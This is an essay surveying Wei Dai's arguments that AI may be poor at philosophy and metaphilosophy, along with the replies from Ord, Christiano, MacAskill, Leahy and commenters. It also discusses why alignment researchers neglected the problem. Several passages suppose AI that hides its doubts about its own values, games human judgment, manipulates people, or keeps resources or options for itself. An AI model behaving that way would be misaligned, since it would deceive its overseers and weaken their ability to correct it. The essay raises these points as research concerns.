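Dai objected to the term "long reflection" because it suggests that humans mainly need more time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argued that humans are too flawed to build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values, because they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Dai also described humans as easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments, and much of their morality as a competition for status that few people discuss openly, even when planning how to improve the world.

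Dai's examples of overconfidence included MIRI in its early years and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder planned to give away a fortune and was convicted of fraud. One reader thought FTX showed dishonesty and bad incentives rather than bad philosophy.

Dai draws hope mainly from the progress humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on these flaws over a very long period. If people preserve the conditions that allowed this progress, and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, it may continue until humanity is fit to reshape the universe. Dai says explicitly that it may also fail.

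Ord agrees with much of this and sees the self-correction as part of the long reflection, though he is not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. He wants to "put out the current fires" and build good defences before people settle down to think, whereas Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has mostly corrected itself, because a flawed humanity could drift towards a wrong answer or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. That seems more likely for a cruel institution, whose victims can complain, than for a mistaken theory that nearly everyone finds convincing.

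Another reader asked how anyone would know when humans were safe. Someone suggested building a mathematical model of the tension between technology and culture and testing it against history, but nobody offered a test that people could use now.

A longer criticism came from a reader who thinks morality is a set of rules that survived because they helped tribes cooperate. On this view, the lack of a workable moral theory is not a flaw, because there was never a true theory to find. The reader thought Dai would instead have to list the specific questions people must answer before doing anything irreversible, and expected the list to be short. Christiano had asked Dai for something similar in 2013. The reader thought the real bottleneck was humanity's inability to coordinate on a large scale, which would also hinder any attempt at self-correction.

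### Protecting thought from competition

Christiano's less demanding proposal, in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), was to separate the two. He used "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want, learning from one another and settling their disagreements, and "competition" to include making money, campaigning and fighting wars. He feared that competition would speed up as AIs took it over, and would push people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to trust whichever AIs were available first.

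A complete truce would have to stop even economic growth, because growth could give one side an advantage later. Christiano suggested that rivals could keep competing but try to keep the competition from shaping what they come to believe. In the extreme case, two societies could stand still while their automated factories and armies carried on without them. Once the people resolved their differences, they could combine what their machines had accumulated. Christiano saw intent alignment as one step towards this, since people can leave the competing only to AIs that are trying to help them.

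This directly answers Dai's earlier worry that careful people will lose their share of the world while they think. It still requires AIs that can make deals and improve themselves without their owners' guidance, and Dai expected those activities to raise urgent philosophical problems. The owners would also need protection from messages designed to change their minds.

### Dai's case for a pause

By 2026 Dai's preferred plan was to stop AI development, probably for several decades, and use the time to make humans more intelligent. Dai had wanted enhancement to come first since 2013. Dai now named three problems that people may be unable to solve without a long pause:

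- Treating AIs well may require an understanding of consciousness.
- Advanced AI may naturally concentrate power, whatever anyone does about it.
- Defending people against AI persuasion may require a solution to metaphilosophy, which could take decades if metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics are any guide.

Dai worried that starting a movement to solve such problems, without warning that they might not be solvable in time, would encourage humanity's usual overconfidence. Dai was also puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of the risk from AI still put it at around 10 percent, and asked why they don't treat the difficulty of philosophy as another reason to pause.

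MacAskill also supports slowing AI down, especially when it reaches roughly human level, but thinks a short delay would bring much of the benefit. In an exchange with Dai on the EA Forum, he suggested that the value of extra time grows at most with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Going from six months to a year would be worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve.

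Dai answered that humanity may have to solve several problems to get a near-best future, and that failing at any one of them could lose most of the value. Dai illustrated this with a formula for the chance of solving one problem, f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), and compared it with f⁴, the chance of solving four such problems if they are independent. With x as the length of the pause in years, the formula gives these results:

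| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade helps half as much as the first with solving a single problem, but slightly more than the first with solving all four, because people are unlikely to have solved all four after ten years.

The formula also assumes that progress is slow. Even with one problem, extending a pause from six months to a year adds less than two percentage points, while extending it from ten years to twenty adds more than twelve. So the disagreement with MacAskill depends at least as much on how fast people could solve the problems as on how many there are. The four problems also may not be independent. If understanding metaphilosophy would help with all of them, one breakthrough could provide much of the progress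 needed.

Dai had other reasons to think that a long pause could be worth much more than a short one. Each new generation of enhanced people might speed up the work, and a little more progress might be enough for humanity to start making good decisions about AI.

Someone in a related discussion thought a pause might be ten times as useful if it came when AI could help with the problems. Dai saw no reason to have only one pause, since an early one would create institutions and a precedent for the next. By the time of a later pause, AI might be speeding up science and manipulation much more than philosophy, or even slowing philosophy down by persuading people that their bad ideas were good.

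MacAskill also favoured preparations that need no delay, such as training AI to work on these problems months earlier and getting powerful people to listen to the results. Dai thought this could backfire badly, because people can only assess the results with their own judgment, and it might be easier for an AI to game that judgment than to make real progress.

### What to do without a pause

Another participant asked Dai how to spend a billion dollars on AI labour if nobody paused. Dai said it depended on what the AIs were good at, but had recently come to think that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice might matter more than good philosophy. Dai suggested that someone with an AI that was good at strategy could start by asking it what questions they should be asking, or what else to do with the money.

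They would still have to decide how far to trust the answers, and persuade governments and the public to trust them. High-level strategy is hard to check for much the same reason as philosophy, since a mistake may become clear only when it is too late to change course. The fallback gives people a better use for AI labour but doesn't remove Dai's original difficulty.

While answering, Dai noticed in AI philosophy's favour that AI could plausibly speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science, since science might have to wait for experiments and they would not. In 2019 Dai had expected AI to favour technology. Dai drew no conclusion from the new possibility, saying only that it seemed worth recording.

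### AI philosophers and badly drawn hands

In January 2024 Dai published *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* on LessWrong. Image generators were then known for drawing hands with too many fingers, even when the rest of the picture was excellent. Dai feared that AI might be similarly bad at philosophy while advancing quickly in science. Philosophical errors are harder to fix, though, because they are harder to spot than extra fingers.

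Dai imagined a saner civilisation in which many philosophy professors worked with AI researchers on the problem and the public could win massive prizes for promising ideas. One commenter doubted that the problem needed special attention, arguing that models could learn philosophy from the existing literature and human ratings. If they were still bad at it, the commenter argued, people would notice and refuse to give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter accepted that people might mistake bad philosophy for good, but thought they might make the same mistake about economic policy, so researchers should work on the general problem of judging AI's output.

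Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but may not recover if many of them use AI to make their present values permanent as proof of loyalty to a religion or ideology. Dai's only answer to many of the commenter's other questions was that the matter was uncertain, and that the uncertainty left plenty of room for danger. That uncertainty is a fair reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that AI will be bad at philosophy.

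### A competition for ideas

Later that year, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt offered $25,000 in public prize money with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. He defined wisdom as roughly the kind of thinking that avoids large-scale errors. A plan made of clever steps can still be unwise if its author has forgotten its purpose. He defined philosophy as the attempt to find answers by thinking, "without the ability to observe answers".

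Entrants could write about automating wisdom or philosophy, what research to do in advance, or which institutions should do it. Cotton-Barratt suggested a "science of philosophy" that would give models new questions, hold back the true answers and see which methods worked. This would need questions with known answers, and philosophy has few of those. He acknowledged that such research might just make AI more capable, but thought that wisdom could fall behind cleverness unless people worked on it.

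The competition drew 90 entries. Dai was going to be one of five judges but withdrew because of timing, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges awarded four main prizes and ten $500 prizes.

Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for essays that trace much of wisdom to solutions people have stored from past experience, such as traditions, rather than ones they work out on the spot. The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, objected that following a tradition can be wise or foolish, depending on whether someone has good reasons to trust it. He didn't want AIs whose advice seemed deep but whose reasoning nobody could follow.

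Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for trying to define philosophy precisely enough to automate it. Ruthenis defined philosophy as finding new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately. The judges liked the ambition, but two of them thought the definition covered only one of the things philosophers do. Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also look for such divisions when they ask whether the world is ultimately made of strings.

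Chris Leong won $4,000 for comparing ways of making AI wise. An AI could imitate people its developers consider wise, learn from human feedback, follow principles derived from a theory of wisdom, or offer decision-makers a collection of wise sayings in the hope that some help. Most of these options have counterparts in Dai's 2013 and 2019 lists, and imitation again raises the question of who picks the people to imitate. Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for an essay on whether people should just build more datasets.

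The results gave researchers some ideas to build on but no method for recognising good AI philosophy. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, had reservations about the most conceptual entries because they would take so long to have any practical effect.

### Whether philosophy is unusual

Dai expects AI to find philosophy harder than science, partly because the two use different methods and people understand those of science much better. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the opposing view of Timothy Williamson, formerly Oxford's professor of logic. Williamson thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. He thinks it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre.

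If that is right, an AI that can do mathematics and physics should also be able to do philosophy. Many copies of it could work on small parts of a problem at once, since progress would not depend on rare visionaries. The post's author had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier but had come to think Dai was more likely to be right.

Dai argues largely by comparing philosophy with science and mathematics. Science has Solomonoff induction and mathematics has set theory, and although both are flawed, philosophy has nothing remotely like them. In Dai's view, anyone who considers philosophy just another science needs to explain why people understand it so much less well than other sciences.

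One critic argued that the classification didn't matter, because most of a list of Williamson's claims still sounded plausible with "philosophy" replaced by "religion". The critic was concerned instead with whether an AI would get feedback on its mistakes. An AI that decides 2 + 2 = 5 will soon fail at something, the critic argued, but one that decides it has a duty to spread a foolish creed could carry on indefinitely.

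Another reader argued that in any field it is far easier to check an answer than to find it. Someone offered chess as a counterexample, where confirming that a move is best is as hard as finding it, because every possible reply matters. Philosophy may be similar, since a good argument has to survive every objection, every reply to those objections, and so on. The reader responded that people can't build much on a conclusion that rests only on an endless exchange like that.

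Dai has used a similar picture, in which the tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially. Nobody knows how much of it to explore, and philosophers who have read the same part still disagree. AI could explore much more of the tree, but it could also produce more philosophy than people have time to read. Many would then be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions.

### Plans for handing over the questions

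Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, said in a 2026 interview with Forethought that letting AI make the most important decisions was the most likely route to a great future. He thinks permanently locking in humanity's present values would be a catastrophe, and drifting without any aim would be little better. The interview also covered how a handover might happen, including through elected AI representatives, and whether humans should be able to reverse it. Adelstein leans towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good, and expects this to match what humans would want after reflection.

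In his essay on AI philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog gave about a 60 percent chance that humanity could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thought AIs would probably get closer to the truth than humans even if they fell short. He added that developers could aim directly for philosophical ability, which evolution never directly selected for, and described two ways to do so.

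In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for disagreeing. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on each judge recognising philosophy that is somewhat better than its own. If each round had a 95 percent chance of rewarding real improvement and not just better rhetoric, ten rounds would all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

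The other plan came from Carl Shulman, who had argued in 2013 that a small team could set itself very high standards of proof. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to the simplicity of a theory. The developers would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as scientific problems and forecasts, and trust the ones that did best on philosophy too.

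This makes good use of the available feedback, but the methods that forecast elections best may not be the best for deciding whether lobsters matter morally. Bentham's Bulldog conceded that good reasoning might not lead to the right ethics unless it starts from the right intuitions. He suggested looking for questions on which very different methods agree. Agreement among AIs is weaker evidence if they all learned their intuitions from the same human writing, because they are then less independent.

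Dai could accept much of this as research but would want to know that it had worked before anyone relied on it. In the discussion about the billion dollars, a participant outlined the view that today's Claude already reasons about philosophy better than the US president or the general public, so people should hand the thinking over to AI. Dai replied that AIs could give different people very different answers, and wondered what answers Grok was giving Elon Musk, whose company made it.

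In an interview with Forethought in June 2026, Dai discussed whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its technical abilities, and whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy or only requires good institutions. Dai had doubted that institutions would be enough in an exchange on the EA Forum. MacAskill and others hope to reach a "viatopia", a state of the world from which humanity is very likely to reach a good future, partly by organising public debate so that better arguments win. Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thought that overcoming this would take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough for everyone to accept, but was open to other ideas.

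### Whether a competent AI would stay aligned

In December 2025 Dai raised a problem that would remain even if AI became good at philosophy. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* starts from the fact that nobody has settled what values are. The arguments for every theory are flawed or inconclusive, so anyone who reasons well about the subject, including an AI, should be uncertain.

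But some of the theories imply that an AI should not always serve humans. If there are objective moral truths, the AI should presumably follow them even when humans want something else. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, the AI has real values of its own, and it can't be sure they match anyone else's. An AI that gives these theories any credence can't be certain that it should be aligned with humans.

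Dai therefore expected alignment training to distort an AI's philosophy. The AI might come to deny that there are moral truths, because that belief fits most easily with serving humans. It might claim to be uncertain about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or it might have doubts and hide them. Dai's main hope, apart from a lasting pause, had been AI that was both aligned and philosophically competent, and this argument weakened that hope. Dai had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how much weight to give it.

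Dai's argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. One commenter suggested dividing the work among different systems, which would help if it prevented this. Another reader expected a well-aligned AI to acknowledge that some moral uncertainty is unavoidable, and asked whether alignment really pushes AIs towards false certainty.

That question exposes a weak point in the argument, because an AI might not need certainty to behave well. A doctor can doubt every theory of ethics and still reliably keep patients' secrets. Dai's worry is more serious when the stakes are very large, because even a small doubt could then give an AI a reason to keep resources or options for itself.

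### The gap in December 2026

AI has clearly made technical progress since the 2019 debate. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The release included a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. There is much less evidence about AI's progress in philosophy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog judged in 2026 that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students or professional philosophers. This is roughly the pattern Dai predicted, though one blogger's impression can't show how far AI's philosophical ability lags behind its technical ability or whether the gap is growing. It might also be hard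 to recognise a model that had overtaken human philosophers, because no program can check philosophical arguments the way Lean checks proofs.

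## Why few alignment researchers worked on the problem

In September 2023 Dai asked on LessWrong why there was "virtually nobody else interested" in metaphilosophy or in making sure that AI is good at philosophy, even as other areas of AI safety attracted more money and talent. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he acknowledged that the problem might be too hard to solve, but thought more people should then be warning about it. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned it.

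### How marginal the concern was

Dai had already complained about silence in 2013, when he wondered in the comments on his post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* why MIRI people often did not respond to his criticisms of their strategy. Only Christiano, among people connected with MIRI, had replied by then, and Dai had not written the post for him. A staff member answered that explaining strategy takes enormous amounts of time, and gave the example of Bostrom, who would need about two and a half years and hundreds of hours of help to write a book covering perhaps 10 percent of the basics. Dai called this a generic excuse. He argued that his posts shared most of MIRI's assumptions and disputed only a point or two each, so he couldn't see whose criticisms were worth answering if his weren't.

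Yudkowsky then joined the discussion, and Dai said he was satisfied. When the staff member offered to answer other posts, Dai had no list of ones that still needed a reply. The complaint is therefore weak evidence of neglect. People may have kept quiet for the reason given by another commenter, who agreed that Dai had found a real problem but hadn't replied because discussing it didn't seem likely to help yet.

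There is better evidence from later years. In 2019 the researcher Richard Ngo published a list of arguments for AI safety that left out Dai's, and Shah called philosophical difficulty a real problem that almost nobody was working on. Readers did not ignore it, however. *Meta-Philosophy*, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, gives these totals for some of Dai's:

| Year | Post | Points from readers' votes | Comments |
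|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* | 68 | 266 |
| 2013 | *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* | 37 | 86 |
| 2019 | *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* | 86 | 45 |
| 2019 | *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* | 67 | 32 |
| 2023 | *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* | 174 | 82 |
| 2024 | *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* | 51 | 26 |

The 2023 post got about half as many points as *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a survey of alignment research that came out almost three months later and linked to the post. People who kept track of the field therefore knew about the concern. But readers could vote for the post without being willing to spend years working on its subject. Other people's posts on the list often drew little response. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in January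 2026, has 30 points and five comments, and dozens of others have one point and no comments.

Attention has grown since 2023, with a prize competition and Forethought's interview with Dai. But in July 2026 a LessWrong commenter called the concern "conspicuously absent" from the mix of projects people were pursuing, and asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. Someone replied that Forethought was "kind of doing" metaphilosophy as part of its work on AI strategy. The first commenter didn't think this was what Dai meant by the word.

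### Leaving it for later

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described the positions of four people he knew, mostly from private conversations. Person A was fairly confident that the first human-level AI would get far ahead of its rivals. If that AI was aligned, it could quickly learn to upload people and leave philosophical questions to the uploads. Person B had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and was pretty sure it would work, but was too busy to write it up. Person C kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working mostly on other parts of AI safety. Person D thought the problem was important and too neglected, but had a comparative advantage in intent alignment.

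None of the four thought the subject was unimportant. If A or B is right, neglecting it may do little harm, but C and D could be making sensible choices and still leave the problem unsolved. In 2018, Christiano had publicly given much the same reason as D. It is a good reason for one person, but it can leave a field with no researchers. Someone who spends ten years on intent alignment gets better at it, and if everyone does this, nobody develops a comparative advantage in metaphilosophy.

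Deferral also made the problem look like part of work that others were already doing. One commenter asked whether all of Dai's concerns came down to intent alignment. On this view, an AI that is told to "maximize ethical goodness" and carries out plans that only sound good isn't doing what the person intended, so it isn't aligned. An aligned AI that was bad at philosophy would try to improve and would keep its options open in the meantime. Another commenter accepted that a broad enough definition of intent alignment could cover such cases, but suspected that people would use the broad definition to justify research that dealt only with the narrow one. The day after Dai's post, Caleb Biddulph published a full-length response, *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?*, which has no comments.

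The best-documented explanation is that researchers deferred the problem, since Bostrom, Christiano and Shah all publicly defended some version of doing so. This explains why people worked on other things first, but not why they seldom mentioned the problem. Person A's plan, for instance, fails if uploading takes longer than expected, and anyone relying on it would have a reason to mention that risk.

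Some people put the problem off because preventing extinction seemed more urgent. Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Dai that he was deeply interested in the topic but expected everyone to die without very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety. He said he could justify little more than thinking about metaphilosophy late at night or on weekends. Dai replied that extinction isn't the worst outcome, and that from a selfish point of view he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that was aligned only in a narrow technical sense. Leahy thought futures full of suffering were extremely unlikely, and that ordinary decent values would prevent most of them.

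### Confidence in home-made answers

Dai later criticised Person B's attitude in general terms. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, from November 2025, begins with a story from Dai's time as an intern in a cryptography research department. Someone elsewhere in the company had invented a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should look random to an attacker, and planned to use it in a product. The standard advice is to choose an established method that has survived many attempts to break it, because an amateur's invention is very likely to be insecure. The inventor rejected this advice, and Dai's boss told Dai to break the generator.

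Dai thought that alignment researchers were in a similar position to cipher designers when they worked on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. They could propose new ideas, but should not be confident enough in them to build something highly consequential on them. Philosophy has no test like trying to break a cipher, so a researcher with a wrong theory may never find out that it is wrong.

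One reader commented on *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* that its advice is good for software engineers but bad for cryptographers, because nobody would invent new ciphers if cryptographers followed it. The reader thought LessWrong was more like the cryptographers. Dai pointed to a footnote saying that he was warning people against deploying their own metaethical ideas, not against thinking of them.

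When asked what researchers should do instead, Dai suggested designing safety plans with acceptable outcomes under every plausible philosophical position, and warning company leaders and governments if this proved too hard. He also suggested trying to solve metaphilosophy, or supporting a pause. Another reader asked why it was all right to invent one's own metaphilosophy but not one's own metaethics. Dai answered that people had put much more effort into metaethics, so they were less likely to have missed an easy idea that everyone would accept. He didn't think a breakthrough in metaphilosophy was very likely either, and recommended trying only to people who might have a very strong comparative advantage in it.

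Overconfidence of this kind probably explains some of the neglect, because people who think they have an answer don't look for one. But Person B is one anonymous example, and Dai's other three acquaintances gave different reasons.

### How few people reach the question

Dai estimated that each of the four steps on his path from science to metaphilosophy left behind 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far. If so, only between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 of those who started with science would reach metaphilosophy, so few others would be expected to work on it.

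One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought that perhaps a few hundred people a year take a path like Dai's and become graduate students in philosophy, as the commenter had. They begin by looking for foundations and end up trying to publish in good journals. The job market rewards them for defending a position firmly. One of the commenter's professors had a cynical theory that authors who find an interesting flaw in their own argument should not mention it in the paper, because a reviewer who notices the flaw will want the paper published in order to publish a reply.

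Few of those students would connect the subject with AI. Another commenter thought that Dai's concern depends on a rare combination of beliefs: that superhuman AI is coming, that its design will decide whether the result is very good or very bad, and that the first such AI will set the rules for the rest of history. LessWrong was once perhaps the only intellectual community where that combination was common. Even there, many people looked down on academic philosophy and might have described the same problem in terms of metacognition or computer programming.

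Someone else thought there was little to explain, since most ideas from one person with no institution behind them attract few followers. The commenter who had compared Dai with the founders of other fields thought Dai could have done more to attract them. Yudkowsky had won an audience for rationality with a long series of essays and some fan fiction, and MIRI had published steady, if slow, progress on its problems. Ten years of regular reports on metaphilosophy might have gathered at least a small group around Dai.

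The record partly supports this criticism. *Meta-Philosophy* lists eleven posts by Dai over 15 years, with none between July 2013 and December 2018 or between July 2019 and September 2023. He argued about the subject at length in other people's comment sections during the first gap, but a newcomer would have had trouble finding those arguments. Dai also considered funding a prize or grants himself, but was disinclined to, partly from inertia and partly because he feared attracting people who weren't careful thinkers, or seeming to pay for attention that the ideas hadn't earned. The 90 entries to the AI Impacts competition suggest that more people would have tried if asked earlier.

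### Problems that leaders can see

Researchers had financial and social reasons to work on other problems. A reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* on the EA Forum found Dai's case persuasive but struggled to imagine anyone switching to the subject, because funding and social approval were pushing promising people into experimental work on intent alignment. The reader thought that anyone who wanted to work on a stranger problem needed savings and had to not care about status. Leahy likewise said that there were no good institutions or funding for such work, and that arguing for a strange idea left him with less credibility when arguing for more practical ones. He asked Dai to imagine telling a politician worried about job losses that the real issue was whether future superintelligences would reason correctly about metaphilosophy.

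Researchers also need signs of progress. One who had been writing short pieces on the scaling of AI told Dai that he was far more effective when he had a clear way to approach a problem, and that the replies to each piece led him to the next. Metaphilosophy has no obvious starting point, and partial results have a small audience.

Dai turned this into a general theory in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and policymakers can understand a *legible* problem, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it seems unsolved. They may deploy one despite an *illegible* problem, which is obscure or commonly overlooked. Dai argued that work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm, because it brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

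Suppose a company will release a powerful AI once it has solved every problem its leaders can see, which will take five years. There is also a hidden problem that needs four years of work. If extra research solves the visible problems in three years, the company releases the AI a year before anyone has solved the hidden one. Making the hidden problem clear to the leaders would be almost as good as solving it, because they would then delay the release.

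Dai had made a similar point in 2023, when Leahy proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train AI as a way to gain time. If governments agree to wait only until someone solves alignment, an early solution leaves less time to work on how people will use AI and what it will do to them. Leahy thought solving alignment would still make disaster slightly less likely.

The theory assumes that leaders will wait to deploy an AI until the problems they can see are solved. One commenter expected competition to make them deploy it even if someone showed them a 20 percent chance that it had catastrophic unsolved problems. Another compared Dai's assumption to the old assurance that nobody would connect a powerful AI to the open internet. If these commenters are right, leaders would deploy with or without solutions, so solving legible problems does less harm than Dai feared, and making hidden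 problems legible would also do less good.

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai wrote that AI's philosophical competence was "largely still illegible and hence neglected". He found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining all the problems on his list to the people who mattered. One hope was that future AI advisers would understand the problems, but many are philosophical, so the advisers would need the competence that Dai feared AI would lack.

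The distinction explains the behaviour of companies and governments better than the behaviour of alignment researchers, many of whom had read and understood Dai's arguments. It affects researchers indirectly, through funders and employers who prefer problems that outsiders recognise. It also changed what Dai asked of others. In a discussion on the EA Forum, he said that AI safety needed more philosophers, but that working on the problems directly was very hard and probably not the best use of their time. He wanted them to make the problems legible to AI researchers and decision-makers instead. By that standard, AI safety needs people to explain why metaphilosophy is unsolved more than it needs people to try to solve it.

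### MIRI's retreat from philosophy

For several years MIRI was the most natural place to work on Dai's concern, since Taylor and Zhu both saw its theoretical work as an attempt to formalise metaphilosophical competence. In 2024 Taylor published a retrospective on the philosophy behind that work, titled *Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview*. "Executable philosophy" meant analysing philosophical questions precisely enough to use the answers in a computer program.

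MIRI also needed less philosophy once it turned to more limited AI. A commenter in a 2026 discussion of Yudkowsky's influence on the field pointed out that the builders of an AI that only enforces a ban on AI, or only uploads people, would presumably need decision theory, but not ethics, metaethics or much of the rest of philosophy. Meanwhile, deep learning produced capable systems without anyone settling the questions MIRI had studied, and large AI companies paid people well to do more conventional alignment research.

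The failure of MIRI's programme can explain at most part of this neglect, because Dai was already struggling to find others to work on the problem in 2010 and 2013, when MIRI's approach had far more influence among people who worried about AI. The failure may be one reason why no larger group took up metaphilosophy afterwards. It may also have made people think that research of this kind had already been tried without success, although MIRI had worked much more on decision theory and logic than on how philosophical reasoning works.

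### Doubts about the problem itself

These pressures would have kept people away even if Dai was right, but some readers doubted that there was a well-defined problem to work on. Leahy called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it, and a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. It had also looked to Dai as if "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", but to him this made it strange that nobody else was working on it.

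Several commenters wanted a narrower starting point. One preferred to begin with a theory of agents and then use it to model an agent that thinks about philosophical questions. This commenter thought philosophy might just be the collection of subjects with no agreed standard of success, with little else in common. Another wanted to collect interesting questions first and see later whether they belonged together. A third asked for one important practical problem that only metaphilosophy could solve. These criticisms explain well why newcomers could find no first step. They don't show that AI will be good at philosophy, because it could still make dangerous mistakes on philosophical questions even if those questions don't belong in one category.

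Leahy also thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing their ideas against the world. He expected to clear up more of his philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would answer and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy replied that starting a company, raising money and debating people had taught him more about his own values than reading had. He compared this to physicists' need for particle accelerators to test their theories.

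Another commenter made this idea more precise, suggesting that people learn rules of thumb in areas that give feedback and then apply them to philosophy, where they sometimes work. For example, the Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money, came from gambling and became an argument about what it means to be rational. If philosophy works like this, it gets riskier the further it moves from anything people have tested. Dai couldn't identify any such rules behind his own early work, except perhaps a general feeling that computer science was worth applying to philosophical problems. Practical experience may well make someone a better philosopher, but neither Leahy nor the other commenter explained how it would help someone check whether an AI's theory of consciousness is true.

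A deeper objection is that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Leahy thought it plausible that people just make up methods based on their assumptions and surroundings, and that no method is right, just as no preferences are right. Dai had also considered this possibility and wished more people would study it.

Someone else in the discussion argued that the lack of a correct method would make the work more urgent. A capable AI might discover a correct method if there is one. Otherwise, people need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand their questions to a more intelligent AI, because no amount of intelligence would let it work out which ones they would have chosen. Leahy agreed that this was "not an unreasonable position", but thought the best way to get there was to gain time and improve global coordination.

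A reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* gave an example of why this could matter. If someone asks an AI how to know whether something is true, it might recommend evidence and logic, or it might discuss the instability of language in the style of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Philosophers from each tradition would call the other answer bad philosophy, and some would say it wasn't philosophy at all. The reader thought that ChatGPT followed the English-speaking, analytic tradition by default, and said that friends from the other tradition disliked it. A developer who trains an AI to do "good philosophy" has to choose a tradition or accept whichever one results from the training data.

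Another commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought that Dai might be mistaking indecision for uncertainty, and that he might only need to choose between two incompatible ways of reasoning rather than find an answer. This commenter noticed that prominent alignment researchers in effective altruism nearly all reasoned about philosophy in the same style, which rejects objective moral truths, and expected to be satisfied with an AI that learned from them. Anyone who doesn't share that style has a reason to worry about who trains the AI.

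In a later discussion, a different critic suggested that the world might need less philosophy, because elites have historically been more likely than ordinary people to commit to a detailed system such as communism or libertarianism. The critic compared philosophy to technology for redirecting asteroids, which could do more harm than good because someone could also use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. The danger is that people will act on their conclusions too soon, which Dai also feared. If AI is going to produce large amounts of philosophy anyway, this danger is another reason to learn how to judge it.

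### How narrow the aim should be

In the July 2026 exchange, the critic who mentioned Forethought was open to some work on metaphilosophy, but thought its scope had to be "dramatically narrower" than solving every problem or finding a perfect ground truth for everything. The critic argued that people could probably secure 80 or 90 percent of the future's value much more easily than all of it, through a mixture of philosophy, politics and trade between groups that want different things. The critic also feared that Dai and others would define a problem so broadly that it had no solution, then use that to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a pause, without showing why the problem had to be solved.

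The other commenter answered that narrowing the aim too early would force people back into the strategies they were trying to find alternatives to. Metaphilosophy is worth studying because people's ways of judging their current plans may be badly wrong, and they would use the same ways of judging to decide what to leave out. The commenter therefore wanted metaphilosophy to be one project among many, with most people working on problems that looked easier to solve.

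This commenter nevertheless disliked the word "metaphilosophy" because readers bring their existing ideas about philosophy to it, and many already picture the kind of person who uses the word and would rather avoid that person. The commenter suggested replacements, including "Rigorous Epistemology" and "Taking Responsibility", but admitted to not having tried very hard.

Each of them has part of the answer. A researcher can't spend a year on "how philosophy works", but could spend one testing whether people can tell a sound philosophical argument from a persuasive but unsound one when an AI has written both. That project would be narrow enough for the critic, and it would test the human judgment that the other commenter didn't want to take for granted. It would still need arguments whose quality people already agree on, and finding enough of them would be a large part of the work.
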